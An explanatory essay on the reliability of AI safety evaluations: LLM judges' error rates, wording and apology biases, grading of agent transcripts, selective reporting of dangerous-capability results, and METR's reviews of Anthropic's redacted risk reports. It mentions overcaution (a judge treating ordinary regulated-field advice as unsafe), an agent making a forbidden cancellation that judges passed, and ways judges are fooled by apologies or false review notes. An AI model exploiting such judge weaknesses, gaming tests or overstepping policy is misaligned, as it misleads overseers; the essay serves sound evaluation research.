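The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the answers being graded as on the answers used to measure its error rate. MLCommons' results show that this assumption can fail badly. Under the formula, the judge should flag at least 37.9% of answers even if all of them are safe, but in the benchmark it flagged 11.08% of the answers to plain requests and 18.65% of the answers to jailbreaks. Correcting those figures with the formula gives unsafe-answer rates of about −59% and −42%, which is impossible.

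The false-flag rate during the benchmark must therefore have been much lower than 37.9%, probably because the answers were easier to grade. MLCommons measured the judge on 859 answers built from 15 requests, 10 jailbreaks and 12 models, while the benchmark used different requests and a different set of eight models. If those eight often refused outright, the judge would have had few difficult answers to grade. MLCommons did measure the 16.4% and 37.9% rates, but only on those 859 answers.

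A judge's error rate can also differ between the models it grades in the same test. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) had two judges, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5, grade the same 3,534 answers to medical questions for unsafe overconfidence. They agreed on 67%. GPT-5.4-nano called 1,147 answers unsafe that Sonnet called safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times. The two judges' unsafe rates differed by 54 percentage points for answers by Gemini 3.5 Flash, but by less than 5 for Grok 4.3. An evaluator who measured a judge's errors on Grok and used them to correct its results for Gemini could therefore be wrong by tens of points.

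MLCommons tries to limit the effect of these errors by grading each model on the ratio of its hazardous rate to that of a fixed reference model, so that part of any error common to all models drops out. This keeps the models in the right order if the error rates are the same for all of them, but it does not remove a constant excess of false flags. For example, if the reference model has a true hazardous rate of 10% and another model has 40%, the judge's measured rates would be 42.5% and 56.2% under the published error rates. The true ratio of 4 would earn the lowest grade, "Poor", but the measured ratio of 1.3 would earn "Good". Subtracting one rate from the other would remove the constant, but it would also shrink the gap to less than half its real size. Maple and colleagues accept that errors may vary between models, attacks and hazards, and may not cancel evenly.

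### A standard that moves with the wording

A judge's strictness depends partly on its instructions. Zhang's *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, published in April 2026, measured this with a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Six models each answered 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and the judge graded every answer under 12 versions of its instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm, but they differed in whether they asked for a claim-by-claim or an overall assessment and in whether they gave the judge an expert persona. Each combination came in three wordings.

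DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a swing of 24.2 percentage points. GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points, and the average swing was 13.4 points. Most of this variation came from the wording rather than the type of assessment or the persona. In every combination, one wording was usually the strictest. In the persona versions, that wording called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator".

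DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every wording, but the order of some other models changed. GLM-5 looked more harmful than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under nine wordings, less harmful under two, and level with it under one. Kimi K2.5 looked less harmful than Sonnet under eleven wordings and more harmful under one. When Zhang resampled the 400 requests, the wording changed the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet in 83.6% of the samples and the order of Kimi and Sonnet in 67.9%. A threshold would be more sensitive to wording than a ranking. If a company had set its limit at 20%, DeepSeek V3 would have met it under three wordings and exceeded it under nine.

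The harmful rate varied most with wording for copyright requests, by 39.6 points, where people could reasonably disagree about what counts as harm. For chemical and biological requests it varied by 4.3 points, but the average harmful rate there was only 5.5%, so the wording could still change the result by a large fraction. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows that different wordings give different results, but not which wording was right.

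Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested judges that read transcripts of AI agents. Rewriting the safety policy without changing its meaning reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the normal variation between runs. Between 18% and 43% of the reversals were on clear-cut cases.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that judges often ignore their instructions. They gave 13 judges a definition of "unsafe" and then changed it. One version made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a request for information about support services. On a set of requests in four languages, each new definition should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. Giving the judges no definition barely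 affected their accuracy under the standard one. They seem to have learned in training what counts as unsafe, and they mostly kept applying that standard.

The judges could follow the new rules well enough. When Alloula and colleagues asked them to sort the same requests into "category 1" and "category 2", using the same definitions but not mentioning safety, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often as they had under the safety wording. Most could also follow an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe, although the Claude models and one other got 15–45% of the genuinely harmful requests wrong. In the main experiments the judges graded users' requests, but the results were similar when they graded models' answers.

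Dangerous-capability evaluations often use unusual standards. An evaluator may want to count as dangerous only help that goes beyond a textbook, or to include a protocol that looks harmless but solves a hard step in making a weapon. A judge that falls back on its ordinary idea of unsafe content will flag too many answers under the first standard and too few under the second.

Judges from different companies also apply different standards. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on about 350 questions and answers. They were fairly consistent about violence and crime but not about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that an AI should not be giving it, while the other judges were far more lenient.

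### Apologies, position and length

To test for bias towards irrelevant features, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took answers to 576 safety-related prompts and altered them without changing their substance, including the harmful content. They began an answer with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond, added a fake source, ended with an offer of further help, or rephrased the answer at greater length. They then asked each judge which of the two versions was safer. The correct judgment was that both were equally safe.

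Nine of the 11 judges clearly favoured the apologetic version. GPT-4 Turbo favoured it by a net 97 points out of 100, while Command R favoured the other version by 49. A model that apologises and then helps anyway could therefore look safer than it is.

The effect was smaller in a more realistic test that compared answers from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's answers raised its win rate by up to 15 points. Swapping the order of the answers had a larger effect, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Longer phrasing changed the results by less than 2.5 points, although many people expect judges to reward length.

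These judges date from 2024, and newer ones are better in some respects. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers on three general benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. The correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's preference was below 0.011 for every judge. Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.125. A score of 0.192 means choosing one position about 69% of the time instead of 50%. The study did not test apologies or safety verdicts, so its results do not show whether newer judges still have the apology bias.

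Evaluators can easily correct for position bias by presenting each pair of answers in both orders, and the bias does not arise when a judge grades one answer at a time. Apologies are harder to remove because they occur naturally and often accompany a real refusal. Judges also respond to claims about the answer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that had tools to check an agent's work for themselves, and showed them a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and found it satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The note led every judge to reverse some correct verdicts, and stronger judges were not reliably more resistant. Evaluators should therefore not show the judge earlier verdicts.

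### Judges grading their own family

Many evaluators worry that a judge will grade models from its own family too leniently, particularly when a company uses one of its models to grade another. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, AISI, 2025) cites several studies that found this bias. In the best known, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that language models can recognise their own writing and tend to score it higher. Research on this bias has mostly concerned the general quality of answers, and its effect on safety verdicts is much less clear.

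A judge's high score for a related model may be deserved, which makes self-preference harder to measure. Suppose a judge gives its own model family an average of 8 out of 10 and a rival 6, while human graders give them 7 and 6. The human graders also preferred the family's answers by one point, so only the other point of the judge's two-point gap is self-preference. Calculating this requires human grades for both models.

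The main safety studies do not settle whether judges are lenient towards their own or related models. In Zhang's experiment, which had no human grades, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the judge and one of the six models tested. Some of the judges in *Safer or Luckier?* also graded answers from their own families, which Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant list as a limitation. MLCommons avoids the most direct conflict by not testing any model that forms part of its judge. This precaution is easy to take, but it does not rule out leniency towards a closely related model.

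### Grading actions from a transcript

AI agents are harder for judges to grade, because an agent's conversation may read well while its actions are wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied this with tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers and can change records in a database. The benchmark scores agents by comparing the final database with the correct one. Im ran 2,160 conversations and had GPT-4.1-mini judge each one from the transcript.

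The judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of conversations when asked twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. Nearly all the disagreement came from the judge passing conversations that the benchmark failed, which it did in 929 of 1,007 cases. In one of these, an agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy, and the conversation ended smoothly.

Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations and found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. Im gave stronger judges the full transcripts of the same 120 conversations, with and without the company's policy document. The table also includes a simple program that checks only whether the task called for a change and whether the agent made one.

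| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple program | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy document made almost no difference to the weaker judges. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes, but only by failing most of the good conversations too. An evaluator who checked only the forbidden changes would have thought the problem was solved.

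The simple program has an advantage over the judges because someone has specified which tasks call for a change. But it cannot check whether an expected change was the right one, and it missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. Automatic checks can also be faulty, as with the coding benchmarks, but when the danger is an action that leaves a record, it makes sense to check the record as well as the conversation.

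### Human graders disagree too

All these error rates treat human labels as the truth, but the labels are often uncertain. At MLCommons, nine people independently labelled the same 40 answers. They agreed closely on whether an answer was hazardous (0.88, where 1 is perfect) but much less on the two scores behind that verdict, which were for practical help (0.63) and for treating the harm as acceptable (0.54). A single person then labelled the remaining 819 answers, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed.

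In Im's study the two graders, Im and a colleague, disagreed about at least one of three questions in 62 of the 120 conversations. The hardest question was whether the agent had followed the policy. They agreed on 65.0% of conversations at first and 74.2% after settling on a clearer criterion. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, allows for the agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

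Both graders called most conversations compliant, so they would have agreed on about 63% by chance. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore only 0.306. None of the four main graders Im compared (the judge with the policy, the judge without it, the program and the benchmark's scoring) did better on this question than a rule that calls every conversation compliant.

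Errors in human labels can make a good judge seem much less accurate than it is, especially when hazardous answers are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are hazardous, and human graders mislabel 10% of the hazardous answers and 10% of the safe ones. They label 90 hazardous answers correctly and also label 90 safe ones as hazardous. A judge that is always right flags only the 90 truly hazardous answers among those 180, so it appears to miss half of all hazardous answers. An evaluator who adjusted the judge to match the labels would make it worse.

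Shared mistakes, by contrast, make the measured error too low. If a confident tone misleads both people and the judge, their verdicts match even though both are wrong. Expert graders also disagree. Anthropic's chemistry experts disagreed sharply about Mythos 5.1, though they were assessing a much harder question than whether an answer is rude or violent. A majority vote would produce a single label in such a case but would hide how much they disagreed. Im kept the original labels, resolved the disputes in a meeting with written reasons, and checked that the main comparisons still held on the labels where both graders had agreed from the start.

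### What the remedies fix

Checking a judge against human labels works best when the labelled answers come from the model under test, because the evaluator can then use a method that does not assume the judge's error rates are equal across models. Suppose the model gives 5,000 answers, and people label a random 200 of them and find 12% harmful. The judge flags 30% of those 200 and 33% of all 5,000. In the simplest version, the estimate is the human rate plus the difference between the judge's two rates: 12% + (33% − 30%) = 15%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a refinement that weights the judge's contribution according to how informative it is.

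This correction requires a new set of labels for every model, and small samples are uninformative when harms are rare. If 20 of 200 labelled answers are harmful and the judge catches 16 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calculates a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty and proposes choosing the mix of labelled examples to narrow it. None of these methods corrects an individual verdict, so when a safety judgment depends on whether a model completed one dangerous task, a person with the right expertise has to read the transcript.

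Evaluators also need a better measure than raw agreement. When 95% of answers are safe, a judge that calls everything safe agrees with the labels 95% of the time. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, as the headline figure. On one benchmark, judges with about 85% raw agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance, but their figure of one-third for chance agreement would produce a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which their raw agreement figure leaves out. Their advice to test a judge on more than one benchmark is better supported, since Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on one and near the bottom on another.

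Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Three judges that are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, produce a wrong majority verdict only 10.4% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20%. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got the best results by combining three judges whose biases partly offset each other. That panel was much less sensitive to irrelevant features than most single judges, and agreed with people about as well as the best of them, but it still reacted to apologies and answer position. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose the panel's members after seeing how each had behaved in the same tests, so it would probably do somewhat less well on new material.

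Changing the judge's task has had mixed results. Alloula and colleagues found that judges followed unusual definitions much better, though still imperfectly, when the options were called "category 1" and "category 2". They warn that a more adaptable judge may also be easier to mislead with false information. Breaking an answer into separate claims did not make Zhang's judge less sensitive to wording. Evaluators can at least grade under several wordings and publish the range of results.

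AISI's contribution is a statistical model that tries to separate the sources of error. In *Skewed Score*, each grade depends on several terms added together:

tendency to score high = baseline + grader + model + (grader × model) + length + item

The grader term measures each grader's strictness. The grader × model term shows whether a grader favours particular models, including its own family, beyond its general leniency. The length term measures a preference for long answers, and the item term accounts for questions that are harder to answer well. Evaluators include the terms that suit their question, and each estimate has an uncertainty range. The method can also show whether graders disagree at random or in a consistent pattern, which a single agreement figure cannot show.

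Dubois and colleagues demonstrate all this on simulated data. Their results show that the model can recover biases deliberately added to the data, but not how well it works on a real safety test. The model needs several graders to score overlapping sets of answers, with enough variety to separate one effect from another. If models from a judge's own family also write the longest answers, for example, it may be hard to distinguish self-preference from a preference for length. The model also measures bias by how a judge differs from human graders, so a mistake that both make will not appear as bias.

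## Selective reporting

Even when every grade is right, an evaluator can change what readers conclude by publishing only some of the results, analyses or evidence. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, this selective reporting mostly leads to false reassurance, because the company that wants to release the model usually decides what to publish.

Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every published statement is true. If a model shows dangerous capabilities on four tests but not on a fifth, a company that reports only the fifth has said nothing false. Selective reporting also doesn't require an intent to mislead. A researcher who leaves out a high score because they believe it was a fluke misleads readers as much as one who wants to hide it.

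Some omissions are legitimate. Publishing a working attack on a browser would put its users at risk, and a company may reasonably keep its training methods from competitors. Such omissions don't distort the safety judgment if readers would reach the same conclusion after seeing the missing material. Readers can't check this themselves, but someone who has seen both versions can, as METR has done for Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the risk that models acting on their own will contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of the first report. METR (2026) read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6.

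A redaction made for a good reason can still remove the evidence a conclusion depends on, as happened in the Anthropic case described below. Most selective reporting is simpler and leaves no visible gap in the text.

### Unpublished tests

In 2025 Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking dangers, but it did not share the results. Readers are worse off when a company publishes one test and never mentions the others, because they don't know the other tests exist.

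Suppose a company runs five independent tests, each of which catches 90% of capable models and wrongly flags 5% of incapable ones, and publishes only one test that the model failed. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 200 are capable, and about 82 of those fail at least one of the five tests by chance. Almost all of the 800 incapable models also fail at least one. The company can therefore show a fail for about 882 models, of which 82 (9.3%) have the dangerous capability. With one test, the share would be 2.6%, and with ten it would be 14%, not far below the 20% that a reader would have assumed before any testing.

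The published test has the same questions and the same score in all three cases. Its value as evidence depends on how many other tests the company ran, and a reader can't work that out from the result.

### The best of twenty

The same thing happens when an evaluator runs one test many times and publishes the most convenient score. Suppose a company has 20 variants of a model that are all equally good, and that chance moves each test score by a standard deviation of 2 points. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. About two-thirds of scores fall within one standard deviation of the true value.) A single score has about a 96.6% chance of landing less than 1.83 standard deviations above the true value. The chance that all 20 scores do so is 0.966^20, or only about 50%. On average, the best of the 20 lands 1.87 standard deviations too high:

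expected best score = true score + 1.87 × 2 ≈ true score + 3.7

The multiplier grows slowly with the number of variants, so most of the harm comes from the first few.

| Equally good variants | Multiplier | Expected error with a spread of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

In practice the variants usually differ, so some of the winner's lead is real. If the true scores also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best-looking of 20 variants scores about 5.3 points above the average. About half of that lead is real, and the rest would disappear if the company tested the same variant again. Retesting the chosen variant therefore removes the error with little extra testing, as long as the company publishes the new score whatever it is.

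*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A few large developers could test several variants privately and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest score among them would be about 2.0 standard deviations too high by chance. The leaderboard's operator, LMArena, replied that every developer was welcome to submit more models, and that a developer was not treated unfairly just because another submitted more. This addresses fairness between companies, but readers who see the winning score still don't know how many variants were tested.

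A company that hopes to show its model is safe has a reason to prefer a low score on a test for a dangerous capability, whereas a developer wants a high score on a leaderboard. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the model's true score is 62, again with a spread of 2. One run has a 16% chance of scoring below 60. Across 20 runs, the chance that at least one does is 97%, and the lowest score averages 58.3. A company that published only its lowest score would appear to have ruled out the capability.

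Reporting a model's best attempt is still legitimate in a capability test, as long as the evaluator says how many attempts there were.

### Choosing the analysis and moving the threshold

An evaluator can also run a test once and analyse the results in several ways. Google DeepMind gave a model one attempt per task on its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Neither figure is false, but a reader who saw only the first would have thought the model far less capable.

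Anthropic once planned to give its models ten attempts at tasks of this kind and count one success as a pass, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved until it succeeds much more often. In 2025 it reported single attempts instead. There may have been a good reason for the change, but readers could notice it only by comparing the new report with the old plan.

Companies can also move a threshold without drawing attention to it. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that models had become too good at one set of biology questions for the test to rule out danger any longer. For the Claude 4 models, it reported that they were below the threshold on the same test and didn't repeat the warning. Moving a threshold can be justified, since evaluators sometimes learn from results that the original was in the wrong place. But if a model scores 62 against a threshold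 of 60 and the company then raises the threshold to 65, readers need to see both thresholds and the reason for the change. If the company reports only that the model is below 65, readers can't tell that it exceeded the original threshold.

### A verdict without its reasoning

A reader assessing a claim that a model is safe needs the result, the result that would have counted as dangerous, and an argument connecting the two. The reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in the first half of 2025 mostly gave only the result, so they did not support the companies' conclusions, even where the conclusions were right.

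OpenAI's report on its model o3 included four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was nearing its limit. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but could not do so yet. It didn't explain why it judged o3 to be below that threshold, or what score would have changed its judgment.

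Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described two groups of network-attack tests as its main indicators of catastrophic hacking risk. In one group, Opus 4 solved the only easy challenge and one of three medium ones. For the other group, Anthropic said only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had passed. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 4 did not have the dangerous capability.

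These examples don't show that either model was dangerous. Answering biology questions at an expert level is far from building a weapon, and a company could fairly say that its judgment draws on discussions with specialists that scores can't capture. But publishing a pass mark would rarely help an attacker, even if other details of a biological test might, and a company can describe the role of expert judgment without revealing anything hazardous.

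The main 2026 reports are better in this respect. The GPT-6 Astra system card gave the marks for its biology tests and explained how OpenAI had set them, and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 explained why a strong score on the RNA task did not settle the CB-2 decision. Readers can now see weaknesses in these arguments, such as the disagreement among Anthropic's chemistry experts. This makes the reports more useful than ones that give a confident verdict without an argument.

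The improvement was uneven. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

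That report had no redactions for METR to comment on, but according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research skill and internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have left this material out. When a company summarises private evidence in a sentence, the page looks complete because it has no black bars to show readers that something is missing.

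### Anthropic's August 2026 report

The next Risk Report is an unusually well-documented example because an outside evaluator read both the public and private versions. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the public claim that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not yet believe it was twice as fast as it would be without AI.

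Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

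The public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was strictly true, but it would have been equally true of an estimate of 1.2 as of 1.97, and those figures call for very different levels of concern. The statement also omitted Anthropic's view that it might already have passed 2. If the estimate of 1.97 had a symmetric uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be about a 46% chance that the real figure was above 2. Anthropic's suspicion that the estimate was too high would reduce that chance, though hardly to the level an ordinary reader would infer from the public wording.

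The number two was important because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its danger thresholds, also uses it. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Progress meets this threshold if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if this is plausibly due to AI automating the research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

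Both conditions leave a lot of room for interpretation. Because of the word "expects", a company could reach the threshold at a measured 1.97 if it thought the rate was still rising. The "fastest sustained rate" depends on which earlier period the company picks for comparison. The timing also makes it harder to judge whether Anthropic set the threshold independently of its results, because the policy took effect in July and the models under review were those of 15 July. This isn't evidence that Anthropic adjusted the threshold to fit, but ruling that out would require knowing the previous wording and when Anthropic first had the speed-up figures.

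In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high. Readers of the public report in August would have learned that the risk was low, but would have had little reason to think the threshold might already have been crossed.

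Anthropic soon moved closer to METR's position. In its filing for a stock-market listing, made at about the same time as METR's reports came out or a few days earlier, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see its unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Anthropic had made some effort to catch selective reporting before publishing in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, code and Slack channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosure that a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's work has a conflict of interest.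 The check was reasonable, since only a reviewer with inside access can answer that question. But Anthropic had trained the reviewer, and METR still found the "less than two" wording less informative than it should have been.

### METR's own estimate and what Anthropic removed

Alongside the review, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data. Brinsa adds that METR had better access than it had expected, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models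 itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and not everyone on the team agreed with the conclusion. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The estimate depends on how the analyst uses that index:

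| Analysis of the index | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not choices such as which models to include or what distribution of task difficulty to assume. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so a company could have justified publishing 1.1 if it preferred a low number, or 2.9 if it wanted to cause alarm. METR published the whole range, so readers can see that the index alone does not establish a doubling.

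Access to private data also changed the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic system card estimated the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and that adding recent unreleased models raised it to about 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems.) He argues that someone looking only at public models could still explain the data as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Omitting unreleased models from a chart may be normal commercial practice, but here it hid part of the trend.

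METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. If the rate has doubled and the causes simply add, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic's claim that AI had not yet doubled its research speed could therefore still have been literally true in October. But the threshold, as Cotra summarises it, depends on whether overall progress has doubled and whether AI is a plausible cause, so Anthropic's claim doesn't settle whether the threshold was met.

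METR had better evidence than the index, but it says in the opening statement of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

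Anthropic's reason is hard to dismiss. A detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to any competitor, and a speedup across the whole industry is one of the things the threshold is meant to warn about. But an outsider would need that same account to check how close Anthropic is to the threshold. Redacting a few technical details around the evidence would not have solved the problem, because the evidence itself was sensitive.

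METR had some protection against misleading redactions. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

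### A veto that Anthropic did not use

Two weeks earlier, METR had published a review on quite different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined another part of the August report, about models pursuing their own aims in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had the right to redact any of the review or block it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all its conclusions. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. METR agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and expects different terms in future.

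Readers could see everything METR had written in the October review, but not in the November assessment. That does not make the October terms better, because a veto affects which reviews are published at all. Suppose half of all outside reviews would be critical and a company blocks four out of five critical ones. Of every ten reviews, the public would see five favourable ones and one critical one, and all six could truthfully carry a note that the company had redacted nothing. An evaluator with the right to disclose redactions can at least warn readers that the public version is incomplete.

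There is no sign that Anthropic has used a veto in this way, and METR's criticism of the February report is some evidence that it hasn't. But the unused veto reassures only readers who already trust Anthropic not to use it. A promise made in advance would not depend on that trust. Some other reviews include a more useful statement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

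### What a verdict is worth without its evidence

A reader of the November assessment has two separate reasons to believe that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. The first is the public data, which point to faster progress but are compatible with anything from a slight increase to almost a tripling. The second is METR's claim itself, whose value as evidence depends on how likely METR would be to make it if it were false.

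This testimony is fairly strong. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, so Anthropic removed evidence but did not filter the verdict. Part of that verdict was also unwelcome to Anthropic, which had provided the access. METR said that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold, contrary to the impression given by Anthropic's own report. Readers can give this finding more weight than METR's agreement that the risk was low, because an evaluator hoping to be invited back has less reason to invent an unwelcome finding than a welcome one.

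A redacted passage can contain evidence against the public argument, or evidence that nobody knows how to interpret, so readers shouldn't assume it supports what they already believe. Mowshowitz reads the heavy redaction as a hint that METR was allowed to make only part of its argument publicly and that the private argument is stronger. The private evidence may well be stronger, since METR found it more informative. But METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to put it together.

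Readers also cannot reuse the verdict as they could reuse evidence. If another evaluator published a figure of 1.3 next month, readers could not tell which team had made the mistake. If METR later found an error in its treatment of the private data, outsiders could not tell how much of the conclusion still held. Anthropic's models also keep improving, and a reader who knows only that the July models posed a low risk cannot tell what change in the evidence would lead the same evaluator to a different verdict on the next ones.

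## Commercial pressure on evaluators

When readers can't see the evidence behind a verdict, how far they should trust it depends partly on what the evaluator stood to gain from it. An evaluator has a conflict of interest if one result would serve them better than another. This differs from bias, which is a lean in the results themselves. An evaluator with a conflict may report honestly for years, and a strong prior opinion can bias one who has no conflict. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a test that METR applies to itself and that even an unbiased evaluator could fail: whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published every detail of a possible conflict.

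The earlier example of 1,000 models shows roughly how much less to trust an evaluator under commercial pressure. An unbiased evaluator with the better test clears 780 models, of which 20 (2.6%) are dangerous. If pressure leads the evaluator to explain away the results for a third of the 180 dangerous models that the test caught, and to clear those models, then 80 of the 840 cleared models (9.5%) are dangerous. A reader who knows only that a conflict of interest exists, and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it has this effect, should estimate that about 3.3% of cleared models are dangerous.

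### A company's own testers

People who test their employer's models have the most direct conflict of interest. The company pays their salaries, decides on their promotions and may give them shares that gain value from a successful launch. They usually know the model best, so outsiders can't simply replace them. They also have a reason to be strict, because their employer will have to deal with the damage if a model they cleared turns out to be dangerous.

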